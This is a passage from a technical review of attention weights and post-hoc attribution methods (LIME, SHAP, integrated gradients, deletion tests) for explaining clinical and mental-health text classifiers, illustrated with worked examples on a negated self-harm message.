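where a larger λ pushes the weights further apart. This met their own objection, because a single trained model now had to produce the alternative weights for every text. On diabetes, one adversary had the same F1 as the original, 0.775, with weights at an average distance of 0.41 on the scale that ends at 0.69. On anaemia, one reached 0.942 at a distance of 0.48. Real models with very different heatmaps and equally good predictions therefore exist, as Jain and Wallace had maintained. There were limits, though. At a distance of 0.65, the F1 on diabetes fell to 0.690, and the weights were hardest to move in positive cases, which fits the exception Jain and Wallace had found.

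**Weights as a guide.** Finally, they trained a simple model that reads each word on its own, and gave it external attention weights. If the weights mark informative words, using them should improve the model's predictions. The table gives the simple model's F1 with weights from each source. The last row gives the F1 of the adversary, used as an ordinary classifier.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film reviews |
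|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 |
| Adversary's own F1 | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.905 |

On the diabetes data, the original weights were far more useful to the simple model than the adversary's. That may be partly because this adversary, trained with a large λ, was a worse classifier than the original. The film reviews give cleaner evidence, because there the adversary was as accurate as the original model, but its weights still helped the simple model much less.

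On anaemia, the two sets of weights performed equally well. Wiegreffe and Pinter attributed this to the data: most of the summaries are positive, and positive ones tend to contain a few telling words, so the adversary's weights stayed closer to the original's than on the other tasks. The distance was still about 0.58, most of the way to the maximum. The task also leaves little room for a difference, since equal weights already reach 0.873.

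The guide test shows that learned weights tend to fall on words informative about the task, but not that the recurrent model depended on those words. Weights from a logistic regression would probably pass the test too, even though they describe a different model.

AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), Wiegreffe and Pinter's plain-language account of their work, recommends running the tests on each model and task and cautions against "a one-size-fits-all stance." Wiegreffe and Pinter did not conclude that attention is a faithful explanation.

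### What is settled, and what turns on the word "explanation"

The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Jain and Wallace showed that a reader cannot infer from a heatmap alone that the prediction depended on where the weight fell. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed this with properly trained models. They also showed that learned weights are not arbitrary, and that the freedom to choose different weights varies a good deal between tasks and between positive and negative cases.

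Later work weakened the argument, which both sides had accepted, that a low correlation with another explanation method counts against attention. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Explanation?*, surveyed the papers that followed and described a 2021 comparison by Neely and others, in which several established explanation methods agreed only slightly with one another. If those methods disagree among themselves, a low correlation with one of them is weak evidence against attention.

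The survey also describes work by Vashishth and others, which suggests that the effect of altering attention weights depends on the task. When a model compares two texts, as in translation or in answering a question about a passage, altering the weights seriously harms its performance. When it classifies a single text, attention acts more like a set of volume controls, and changing the weights matters less. Most clinical classifiers read a single text, so this evidence gives less support to using attention to explain their predictions.

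Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that if an explanation only has to be plausible, the fact that other heatmaps exist doesn't count against the one shown. Doctors often give one sound reason for a decision when several would do. If an explanation has to be faithful, they agree that exclusivity is reasonable to ask for and that the adversarial models they trained should concern researchers.

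Developers of clinical software have adopted the weaker sense of explanation, in which a rationale need only be plausible. Feng, Shaib and Rudzicz (2020), in *Explainable Clinical Decision Support from Text*, built a model that predicts sepsis and death from intensive-care notes and shows the weight of each sentence. They wrote that attention offers plausible rationales even though it may not fully represent the model's behaviour. This is defensible if clinicians know about it, but they can't tell from a heatmap whether its developers meant it to represent the model's behaviour or only to offer a plausible rationale.

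One disagreement would remain even if everyone adopted the same definition. Suppose two models give the same probability for every patient, but one depends on the word "insulin" and the other on "metformin", another diabetes drug. Jain and Wallace treat two different heatmaps for the same prediction as a sign that neither can be trusted. On Wiegreffe and Pinter's view, each heatmap could be right about its own model. Following Jacovi and Goldberg, Bibal and colleagues trace the difference to whether one compares predictions or whole models.

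Developers can also deliberately hide a model's reliance on certain words from people reading the heatmap by training the model to give those words little attention weight.

### Variation between training runs

Something like the insulin and metformin case can happen in practice, because retraining the same model on the same data can change its heatmaps. Different random starting weights and a different order of training examples lead to different final weights, often without noticeably changing accuracy.

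Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *When Attention Fails*, extended the comparison from eight models to 1,000. They trained variants of an LSTM with attention, each from a different random start, to predict death and to sort patients by severity. For the same patient, the attention weights differed considerably between variants and did not consistently highlight the same measurements at the same times. The data were time series of clinical measurements, not text.

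Studies of ordinary text have found similar variation, though not in the attention weights of a recurrent model. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) compared the explanations of 100 equivalent classifiers of news text, all built on CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT. In the two short texts it examined in detail, every token received some importance from at least one model. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, found that the amount of variation differs between classes marked by the presence of telling words and classes marked by their absence. The diabetes task has this structure, and its positive and negative cases behaved differently in the 2019 experiments.

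Yadav and Subbian treat the inconsistency as evidence against faithfulness, but the heatmaps could all differ and still be faithful if the 1,000 model variants used different measurements. To rule that out, one would have to check each heatmap against its own model, for example by removing the highlighted measurements and seeing whether that model's output changed.

Whatever that check shows, heatmaps that change when a model is retrained are a practical problem. Suppose a clinic retrains its suicide-risk model every six months, and the same message gets the same score but different highlighted words. A clinician who took the old heatmap as information about the patient would have been mistaken, even if it was faithful to the model, because it described at most one of many models that the same data could have produced. A developer can measure how much the heatmaps vary with little effort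 by training the model several times and comparing them before showing any to clinicians.

### More favourable results for corrected attention

Some recent experiments on clinical time series are more favorable to attention. *CVTA* (2026) applied a version of Serrano and Smith's removal test to data from PhysioNet, a public archive of medical measurements, and concluded that the weights are faithful. Removing the three variables with the highest weights raised the average squared error by 0.042, while removing the three with the lowest weights had almost no effect. However, this test is easy to pass. Serrano and Smith also found that high weights usually matter more than others, yet attention still did worse than gradients when they compared complete rankings.

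Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) made a more demanding comparison in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, testing six explanation methods on three prediction tasks with diagnosis codes and laboratory results from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. They scored a method highly if removing the inputs it ranked as important changed the prediction and removing the rest did not. The attention-times-gradient method of Chefer and colleagues beat random highlighting in all six combinations of model and task where it could run, and beat each of the other methods in at least four. Fan and colleagues conclude that attention explains predictions well "when leveraged properly". They did not test raw attention weights, so the result does not support a plain heatmap of those weights.

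*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes another correction, for large language models. The method removes parts of the input, records how the output changes, and learns how much each attention head should count when predicting those changes. The combined weights matched the quality of much slower methods. Attention weights evidently contain information about what a model uses, but the method had to measure the model's behaviour to extract it.

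### Attention heatmaps in depression research since 2025

Few of these cautions have changed practice in mental health. *Psychologically-Grounded Graph Modeling for Interpretable Depression Detection* (2026) notes that most explainable methods for detecting depression still rely on attention weights or on linguistic features chosen in advance. Outside mental health, *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of how transformers fail, calls raw attention maps unreliable as causal explanations but notes that developers still use them widely for debugging. *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), a study of medical documents, says the debate over attention as an explanation is still open.

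*DepressionX* (2025), a model that grades the severity of depression in social media posts, ranks words and sentences by attention and presents the top ones as the most influential in its decisions. These include swear words, slang and sexual references. An attention ranking alone cannot show whether the model depends on such language.

*AttentionDep* (2025), which performs the same task, acknowledges that scholars have reached only a weak consensus on attention. It defends its heatmaps by arguing mathematically that a feature's attention weight scales the rate at which the output changes with that feature. This is true of hidden states if the weights are held fixed, but it doesn't follow for words once an encoder has mixed information from several words into each hidden state.

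Kumar, Sangwan and Sharma make the strongest claim for attention in *SleepDepNet*, published in May 2026. They write that heatmaps of their model's weights let mental health professionals understand why it flagged a post. The model is a transformer trained on 50,000 Reddit posts to judge both sleep quality and depressive sentiment. For a post about feeling "hopeless and exhausted" after a sleepless night, its heatmap gives high weights to those two adjectives.

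They support this with three example heatmaps and with the finding that removing the attention mechanism lowers the combined F1 from 0.88 to 0.84. The drop shows that attention helps the model perform, which is the first of Wiegreffe and Pinter's conditions. It does not show whether the highlighted words produced a given flag.

The heatmaps may also look sensible because of how the posts were labelled. Kumar and colleagues first labelled the posts with keyword lists, and later corrected some of the labels with ChatGPT and human reviewers. "Awake all night" was a keyword for poor sleep, and it is also highlighted in their example post about poor sleep. Even if that heatmap is faithful, it may show only that the model has learned the keyword rule.

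Besides the words of the post, the model also receives separate scores for sentiment, emotion and topic, which a clinician cannot see in a heatmap of the post. Removing the sentiment and emotion scores caused the largest drop in the combined F1, to 0.79. Removing attention caused a smaller drop.

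## How post-hoc methods score words, and where the scores go wrong

Attention weights come from a step inside the model, and a large weight does not necessarily have a large effect on the output. Post-hoc attribution methods score each word by how much it affects the output. They either change the text and measure the difference in the output, or calculate how the output would respond to a small change.

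*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compares 26 methods that measure that difference by removing parts of the input. The methods vary in how they remove a word, which output they track, and how they turn the results into one score per word, and each of these choices can change the heatmap.

### Leave-one-out and Shapley values on a negated sentence

Leave-one-out, also known as occlusion, removes one word, runs the model again and records the change:

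score of word i = f(whole text) − f(text without word i)

Suppose a patient's message includes "I'm not going to hurt myself", and a developer scores "not going to" and "hurt myself" as one unit each. With the rest of the message unchanged, the model gives these probabilities of a crisis:

| Phrases kept | Probability |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| "hurt myself" only | 0.80 |
| "not going to" only | 0.10 |
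| Both | 0.15 |

Removing "hurt myself" lowers the probability from 0.15 to 0.10, so the phrase scores 0.05. Removing "not going to" raises it from 0.15 to 0.80, so that phrase scores −0.65.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payment among players who earned it together. For text, the method starts with neither phrase, adds them one at a time, and averages each phrase's effect over every possible order. If "hurt myself" comes first, it raises the probability by 0.70. If it comes second, it raises it by 0.05. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.375. For "not going to", the two effects are 0 and −0.65, which average −0.325. With n words, the formula is

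φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other words, |S| is the number of words in the set, and v(S) is the model's output when only those words are present. The fraction is the share of orderings of all the words in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

Both pairs of scores are correct, but they measure different things. Leave-one-out measures how the model's output for this message would change if one phrase were removed. Shapley values measure how much each phrase contributes on average, with and without the other. The scores differ because the phrases interact. On its own, "hurt myself" adds 0.70 and "not going to" adds nothing, but together they add 0.65 less than the sum of those effects. Leave-one-out includes the whole −0.65 in each phrase's score, while Shapley values include half in each. A full description of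 this example needs both separate effects and the interaction, but each method reports only two numbers.

A clinician would read the message differently depending on which heatmap she saw. With leave-one-out, "hurt myself" has almost no colour, so the model seems to have discounted the mention of self-harm. With Shapley values, the same phrase is the strongest sign of danger in the sentence, nearly cancelled by a sign of safety. She might call the patient after seeing the second heatmap but not the first. Neither heatmap shows that the message would score 0.10 without the sentence, which is still above the 0.048 threshold worked out earlier from Cerebral's view of false alarms.

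Leave-one-out works poorly when a text repeats information, as clinical notes often do. Suppose a note records suicidal intent twice, and the model outputs 0.05 with neither statement, 0.97 with either one and 0.98 with both. Removing one statement lowers the output by only 0.01, so the heatmap is almost blank even though the model is nearly certain. By contrast, the Shapley value of each statement is 0.465.

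### LIME and SHAP

Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every combination of words. Ten words have 1,024 combinations and thirty have more than a billion, so software has to estimate the scores from a sample of them.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a sampling method called LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME makes many versions of the text, often thousands, by deleting random words and runs the model on each. It then looks for a simple formula that predicts the outputs from which words are present:

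g(z) = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Here zᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is missing, and wᵢ becomes the word's score. LIME chooses the numbers b and wᵢ that minimise

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]², where π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

The weight π falls as D, the distance between a version and the original text, increases, so versions with few deletions count for more. The developer sets σ, which controls how quickly π falls. LIME also limits the formula to a fixed number of words, such as ten, to keep the explanation short.

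The negated message has four versions. If LIME gives a weight of 1 to the version with both phrases, 0.5 to each version with one phrase, and 0.1 to the version with neither, it scores "hurt myself" 0.18 and "not going to" −0.52. As the weight on the version with neither phrase shrinks towards zero, the scores approach those of leave-one-out. If all four weights are equal, the scores match the Shapley values. Clinicians can't see σ on the heatmap, although it partly determines what the colours mean.

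The formula can also fit badly. In this example it predicts 0.53 for the version with neither phrase, but the model gives 0.10. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear formula if the model is strongly non-linear close to the text. They suggested measuring the fit and showing the result to the user.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which uses Shapley values to explain predictions. They proved that, among explanations that give each feature one score and add the scores up, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores plus a base value must equal the model's output. A missing feature must score zero. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, its score must not fall.

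Their sampling version, Kernel SHAP, keeps LIME's fitting procedure but changes the weights. For a text of n words, a version with k words left gets the weight

π = (n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of n. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or n, which forces the formula to match the model exactly on the empty text and the whole one. For the negated message, this gives 0.375 and −0.325 again.

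The proof of uniqueness doesn't define what it means for a word to be missing. Lundberg and Lee treat a missing word as unknown and average the model's output over the text that could take its place. This is hard to calculate, so common versions of SHAP treat words as independent. But in psychiatric notes, "ideation" usually follows "suicidal", and these versions will pair "suicidal" with text from unrelated notes.

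Respecting the link between "suicidal" and "ideation" causes a different problem. A model might not use "ideation" at all, but the word would still get a high score because its presence suggests that "suicidal" is there too. Covert and colleagues argue that only respecting such links is consistent with the rules of probability. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites studies in which this approach gives large scores to irrelevant features. For someone who wants to know what the model uses, treating words as independent seems the better choice, even though it feeds the model strange text.

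### Gradient times input and integrated gradients

Gradient methods do not delete anything. Gradient times input takes the list of numbers that represents a token before the encoder mixes in the context, multiplies each number by its gradient and adds up the products:

score of token i = Σ xᵢₖ × ∂f/∂xᵢₖ

Here xᵢₖ is the k-th number for token i. A single backward pass gives the gradients for every token, so the method takes little compute even for long notes. The AttInGrad method in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* (Edin, Borgholt and colleagues, 2024) uses the length of the vector of products instead of their sum. That length is never negative, so AttInGrad's heatmaps cannot show that "not going to" lowered the probability.

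To apply gradients to the negated message, let x and y stand for "hurt myself" and "not going to", with 0 for absent and 1 for present, and suppose the model's output is

f = 0.10 + 0.70x − 0.65xy

This formula gives all four probabilities in the table. When both phrases are present, the gradient is 0.05 for x and −0.65 for y, so gradient times input gives the same scores as leave-one-out.

A gradient can be zero even for a feature that made a large difference. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with an output that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit for the rise. Similarly, gradients are close to 0 when a message contains so many signs of crisis that the predicted probability of crisis is already close to 1.

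Their solution, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline x′, an input meant to carry no information, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x:

score of feature i = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × average gradient for feature i along the line

In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives x the full credit of 1. For the negated message, with a baseline of 0 for both phrases, the scores are 0.375 and −0.325, the same as the Shapley values.

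Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree here because the formula is simple, but they can disagree on other formulas. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, here 1 and 3, with both baselines at 0. Integrated gradients credits the whole output to the input of 1, while Shapley values split it equally between the two inputs. They call the preference between these answers "somewhat subjective".

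In practice, software averages the gradient at a number of points along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum of the scores within 5% of the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. For a translation model, they used up to 1,000 points. Comparing the sum with this difference can reveal errors in the calculation, but not whether the baseline was sensible.

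### LIME on 467 discharge summaries

In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) examined how LIME behaves on hospital notes. They took 467 discharge summaries of adults with kidney stones from MIMIC-IV and trained ModernBERT, a recent encoder, to predict whether each patient's hospital stay was longer than the group's median. The model processed at most 1,024 tokens of each summary. Although the task is not psychiatric, the notes contain the shorthand, numbers and fragments found in most clinical writing.

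One test removed LIME's ten top-ranked words one by one from each of 20 summaries. The model's confidence usually dropped sharply after the first word or two and changed little after the third or fourth. Removing random words had a weaker and more gradual effect. LIME had therefore found words that mattered, but the bottom half of its list added little. The test cannot show that those lower-ranked words were irrelevant in the intact summary, because they were removed only after the strongest words were gone.

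Miok and colleagues also pooled the top ten words from 20 summaries. Among the most frequent were underscores, numbers, "no", "and" and "Your". After they filtered out such tokens, the list included "pain", "blood", "cystoscopy" and "ureteral". They call the filtered tokens non-informative and blame LIME for highlighting them, but there are other possible explanations. Such a count favours words that occur in every summary. The underscores in MIMIC replace names and dates removed to protect privacy, and a long stay may well produce more of them, so the model could be using them. The paper doesn't report the model's accuracy, and a weak model might depend on odd tokens. The word "no" may also be informative, since it can reverse the meaning of a finding.

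The last demonstration used LIME to create 500 versions of a short note, written for the purpose, about a woman with chest pain. Each version had random words missing. For 86 of them (17%), the model predicted a long stay with a probability above 0.75. One of these ended "Labs: CK-. : for nitroglycerin" and scored 0.778.

Miok and colleagues see this as a fundamental flaw in methods that delete words. But a classifier has to return some number for any input, and the fragment still mentioned diabetes, chronic disease and pain. The full note was also unlike the training texts, because its patient had a suspected heart problem, not kidney stones. The result matters mainly because LIME fits its formula to these outputs, so the model's behaviour on notes that no doctor would write affects which words a doctor sees highlighted.

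### Unnatural deletions and the choice of baseline

The score for the negated message has the same weakness. Deleting "not going to" from "I'm not going to hurt myself" leaves "I'm hurt myself", which few patients would write, so the score of −0.65 combines the loss of the negation with the effect of broken grammar. Deleting only "not" leaves a natural sentence with the opposite meaning. Developers can replace the deleted words with a neutral placeholder to keep the other words in position, but a classifier trained on complete notes may never have processed one. Unnatural text is a particular problem for Shapley values because their calculation also uses versions with most of the text missing.

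Every method that removes words or starts from a baseline compares the text with something else. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a review of attribution methods, reduces the choice of baseline to the question "Compared to what?" For integrated gradients on text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline in which every word vector is all zeros. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so zero is a natural limit, but they acknowledge that no real text corresponds to it.

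SHAP's baseline is often the model's average output over a collection of texts, and the choice of collection can change what a heatmap shows. Suppose the crisis model averages 0.02 over all patients' messages and 0.25 over those that pass a filter for worrying phrases. The scores for a message with a probability of 0.15 must add up to 0.13 with the first baseline and −0.10 with the second, so its words raise the risk overall compared with all messages but lower it compared with filtered ones. Crisis workers who see only filtered messages might find the second comparison more useful, but they would need to know which one the heatmap used.

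Absent words can also have scores. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that the SHAP score is

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

If "hurt" has a positive weight and is missing from a message, xᵢ is 0 and the score is negative. In a model like Cerebral's logistic regression, the score measures the word's effect on the sum s, before the model converts s into a probability. The missing word makes the patient look safer than average, but a heatmap can't show this because it only colors words that are in the message.

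### Split words, abbreviations and repeated negation

When an encoder splits "hopeless" into "hope" and "less", deleting the second token leaves "hope". The resulting score compares "hopeless" with "hope", when the developer probably meant to compare it with no word at all. Deleting whole words avoids this, but requires sensible rules for where words end. For example, in the chest pain note, LIME's deletions cut "CK-MB", a heart enzyme, down to "CK-".

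Abbreviations carry a lot of meaning in few characters. An example record in Edin and colleagues' paper describes a patient with "CAD, DMII presenting from an OSH", meaning coronary artery disease and type 2 diabetes in someone transferred from an outside hospital. In a psychiatric note "SI" usually means suicidal ideation, but elsewhere it can mean the sacroiliac joint in the pelvis. A high score on "SI" shows that the abbreviation affected the output, but it doesn't show which meaning the encoder gave it.

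Clinical notes also contain many tokens that no one would mark as evidence. In the discharge summaries that Edin and colleagues used for testing, tokens without letters or digits made up 32.2% of all tokens but only 5.8% of those inside evidence spans. A method that scores every token separately therefore gives about a third of its scores to punctuation and formatting fragments.

Negation is also harder to score when the same word occurs several times. LIME's original design for text records only whether a word is present, so deleting "no" deletes it everywhere. In a note that says "no fever", "no chest pain" and "no suicidal thoughts", the word "no" gets one score, and a clinician cannot tell which denial affected the result.

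Scoring phrases avoids some of these problems. In an illustration by Ribeiro and colleagues, "no fatigue" is a single item that counts against flu, while sneezing and headache count in favour. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports this approach with a proof that scores for single features cannot represent some simple functions in which one group of features is correlated, but scores for groups can.

If the developer treats "not going to hurt myself" as one unit, its score is 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05. From this score, the clinician can see that the phrase hardly affected the result, which is probably what she most needs to know. But the score hides the strong effect of "hurt myself" on its own, which a developer would want to see. Someone also has to decide which words belong together before the scoring starts. Miok and colleagues suggest using software for this that detects medical terms and multi-word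 expressions.

### Long notes and repeated runs

Many encoders accept only a limited number of tokens. A limit of 1,024 would cut off roughly the last third of a typical MIMIC-III discharge summary, where medication lists and follow-up plans often appear. Words after the cutoff cannot affect the prediction. If the heatmap shows the whole summary, they look the same as words that the model processed but that had little effect on the prediction.

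Deletion can make this worse if the software deletes words before it truncates the text, because later words then move up into the space. A version with 300 tokens deleted may contain 300 tokens that the model had not seen in the original, so the change in output partly reflects the new text. Replacing words with placeholders instead of deleting them prevents this.

LIME can also give different scores each time it runs, because it deletes words at random. Ribeiro and colleagues described it as "fairly robust to sampling noise", since altered versions of the text that are far from the original get little weight. But *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argued that users should not overlook the sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. Miok and colleagues list instability among its problems on clinical text, but they do not report running it repeatedly on the same note.

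A rough calculation suggests why LIME has difficulty with long notes. To make each altered version of a note, LIME deletes a random number of words, with every number equally likely. Of 5,000 versions of a 1,000-word note, about 50 will be missing ten or fewer words. Those 50 versions have about 275 deletions in total, so most words in the note are never missing from a version close to the original. Their scores depend on versions with many deletions, or on very little data if σ is small. A different random sample could change which words reach the top ten.

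Fixing the random seed gives the same heatmap every time but does not make the scores more accurate. It would be more honest to run LIME several times and show how much each score varies, though this takes more computing. Leave-one-out and gradient methods with a fixed baseline always give the same scores for the same model and text. But stable scores are not necessarily trustworthy. Sarpong and Commey note that manipulation can produce almost any heatmap with very little change to the prediction.

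### What the impossibility results prove

People often use a word's score to predict what the model would do if the text were different. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that these predictions can fail entirely when the scoring method is complete and linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients are. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average output at the baseline. It is linear if, for any model that adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's effect.

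Two versions of the crisis model illustrate the problem. Model A is the one used so far, and Model B gives different probabilities when one phrase is missing.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither phrase | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "hurt myself" only | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| "not going to" only | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Both phrases | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Shapley value of "hurt myself" | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Shapley value of "not going to" | −0.325 | −0.325 |

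The two models give the message the same probability and its phrases the same Shapley values. But deleting "hurt myself" lowers the probability to 0.10 in Model A and raises it to 0.25 in Model B. No one could predict this difference from the scores.

The theorem concerns small changes to a feature that can take many values, such as one of the numbers that represent a token. For any model behaviour close to the text and any score, a flexible enough class of models, such as neural networks, contains a model with both. The proof keeps the model fixed near the text and changes its behaviour further away, where the baseline lies, until it produces the chosen score.

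It follows that a test based only on the score cannot be sure to beat guessing. Suppose someone uses the score to decide whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. In the worst case over all the models allowed,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of not reporting it when it is absent. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which is the best result the formula allows.

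Bilodeau and colleagues' result does not prove that SHAP or integrated gradients calculate their scores wrongly, or that every attribution method fails. Plain gradients are reliable for small enough changes, and leave-one-out measures the effect of a deletion directly. The result also does not apply to linear models, because all the usual methods recover their behaviour. Sarpong and Commey overstate the result when they summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

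A worst-case result also doesn't show how often the scores fail on real models. For one very simple family of curves, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the sign of the score is wrong at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image, and tested whether the scores could identify which way to change a feature to raise the output, and which features the output was sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing on the tabular data, but no method did on the images.

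None of the eight datasets contained text, so it is uncertain how far the result carries over to a depression or suicide-risk classifier. An encoder is certainly flexible enough for the theorem to apply, but experiments on clinical notes are needed to show whether training on them tends to produce well-behaved models.

Other critics object to the requirements themselves. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) collects examples in which exact SHAP scores mislead, and says the popular SHAP software adds to the problem because it only approximates those scores. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls completeness too restrictive. It starts with very simple functions whose explanation is not in doubt and uses them to build scores for complicated models.

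### Narrow questions that a score can answer

Defenders of post-hoc explanations accept that these are approximations. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that an explanation can be useful without reproducing how the model works. Doctors rely on colleagues whose stated reasons may not match how they reached a judgement, and scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. The paper also cites an experiment in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its input changed.

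That experiment is consistent with the impossibility theorem, because explanations can help people predict the behaviour of particular models even if they aren't guaranteed to help with every model. Without that guarantee, the benefit has to be shown for the model and task in question, and the medical study that Hatherley and colleagues rely on most used chest X-rays, not clinical notes.

In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) offer a more precise defence by comparing explanations to statistics such as the p-value, which summarise something complicated and are easy to misread. They argue that a summary is useful when it is clear which question it answers, such as "What would have to change for a different result?" They consider "Which features are important?" too unclear, because the methods meant to answer it give very different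 answers.

By this standard, leave-one-out has a clear use if the screen shows what the score means. Shapley values can have one too, but they average over every order in which the words could be added, which is harder to explain to a busy clinician and less related to the decisions she has to make. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for researchers who report attribution scores, so that readers can see the assumptions behind them.

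Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then testing the model directly. This can take many runs. They estimate that it takes about 20,000 to find out, with over 90% sensitivity, whether an image model responds to small changes in a ten-pixel watermark. Questions about a short message often take far fewer. One more run is enough to find out whether the negated message would still be flagged without "hurt myself". The software could then show the clinician that the probability would drop from 0.15 to 0.10 and still be above the threshold.

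## How explanations are tested, and how the methods compare on clinical text

Different methods highlight different words in the same message, so a developer needs a way to choose between them. Faithfulness tests change the text and measure how the model's output changes. Plausibility tests compare the highlighted words with those an expert would pick, or rely on the expert's rating. The most direct comparison on clinical notes used both kinds of test, and the ranking of the methods depended on the test.

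### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Suppose a classifier gives a note a 0.90 probability of depression, and a heatmap colours five words most strongly. A developer deletes those five words and runs the model again, and the probability falls to 0.30. She then runs the model on the five words alone and gets 0.80. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets for testing explanations, turned these two steps into the measures that most later work uses:

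comprehensiveness = f(whole text) − f(text without the top words) = 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60

sufficiency = f(whole text) − f(top words alone) = 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10

Comprehensiveness should be high, because deleting words the model relied on should lower the probability. Sufficiency should be low, because those words alone should give nearly the same probability as the whole text. The name is confusing, since a low score means the words are sufficient.

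In these formulas, f is the probability of the class that the model predicts. With a low threshold, however, the clinic can flag a message whose most likely class is "no crisis". The invented message from the first section is one example, with a crisis probability of only 0.12. To test an explanation of the flag, the developer should use the crisis probability as f. A heatmap that colours "me again" then has a comprehensiveness of 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.10, and one that colours "hopeless" and "can't sleep" has 0.12 − 0.11 = 0.01. The test correctly favours the first heatmap, although it looks broken, because removing "me again" lowers the crisis probability more.

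The two measures can also disagree about one heatmap. In the note that records suicidal intent twice, the model outputs 0.98 with both statements and 0.97 with either one alone. If the heatmap colours only the first statement, its sufficiency is about 0.01, which is nearly perfect, but its comprehensiveness is also about 0.01, which is very poor. Both results are correct, because either statement is enough for the model. A developer who reports only one of the measures can therefore mislead readers about the heatmap's quality.

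The scores also depend on the number of words deleted. DeYoung and colleagues therefore delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the results, a measure called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC).

*Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025), a study of cancer reports, uses the terms differently. It treats high sufficiency as good, and it takes its probabilities from models trained separately on full reports, on the passages people had marked as evidence, or on the remaining text. This shows whether the marked passages contain enough information for a model to learn from, but not whether a model trained on full reports relies on them. Both scores also shifted with the number of examples of each cancer type, so they partly reflect how much data the models had.

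### Why deletion tests are disputed

In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) sort the usual criticisms of deletion tests into three groups. The most serious is that deletion produces texts unlike anything in the training data. When the probability drops, the model may have lost information it needed, or it may be responding erratically to a strange input. For example, 17% of randomly thinned versions of the chest pain note described earlier received a confident prediction of a long stay. Replacing words with the encoder's own placeholder for hidden words reduces the problem for models trained with that placeholder. Some researchers instead retrain the model on texts with the words missing, so that gaps are familiar input, but they are then testing a different model from the one the clinic uses.

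Some critics also object that the shortened texts make no sense to people, but this matters less because faithfulness concerns how the model responds to the text.

The remaining criticism is that a deletion test is itself a way of scoring words, so it favors methods such as LIME that also work by deletion. In DeYoung and colleagues' results, LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets, but part of that success may only reflect its resemblance to the test. The resemblance is useful when a clinician wants to know whether a message would still be flagged without a certain phrase, because she needs a method that predicts the effect of deletions well.

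### Why scores from two models cannot be compared

Explanations that score better for one model than for another are not necessarily more faithful. Edin and colleagues show this with two simple models whose correct explanations are known. Each takes four words as input and adds up their contributions, which are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. Both output 1.0 when all four words are present.

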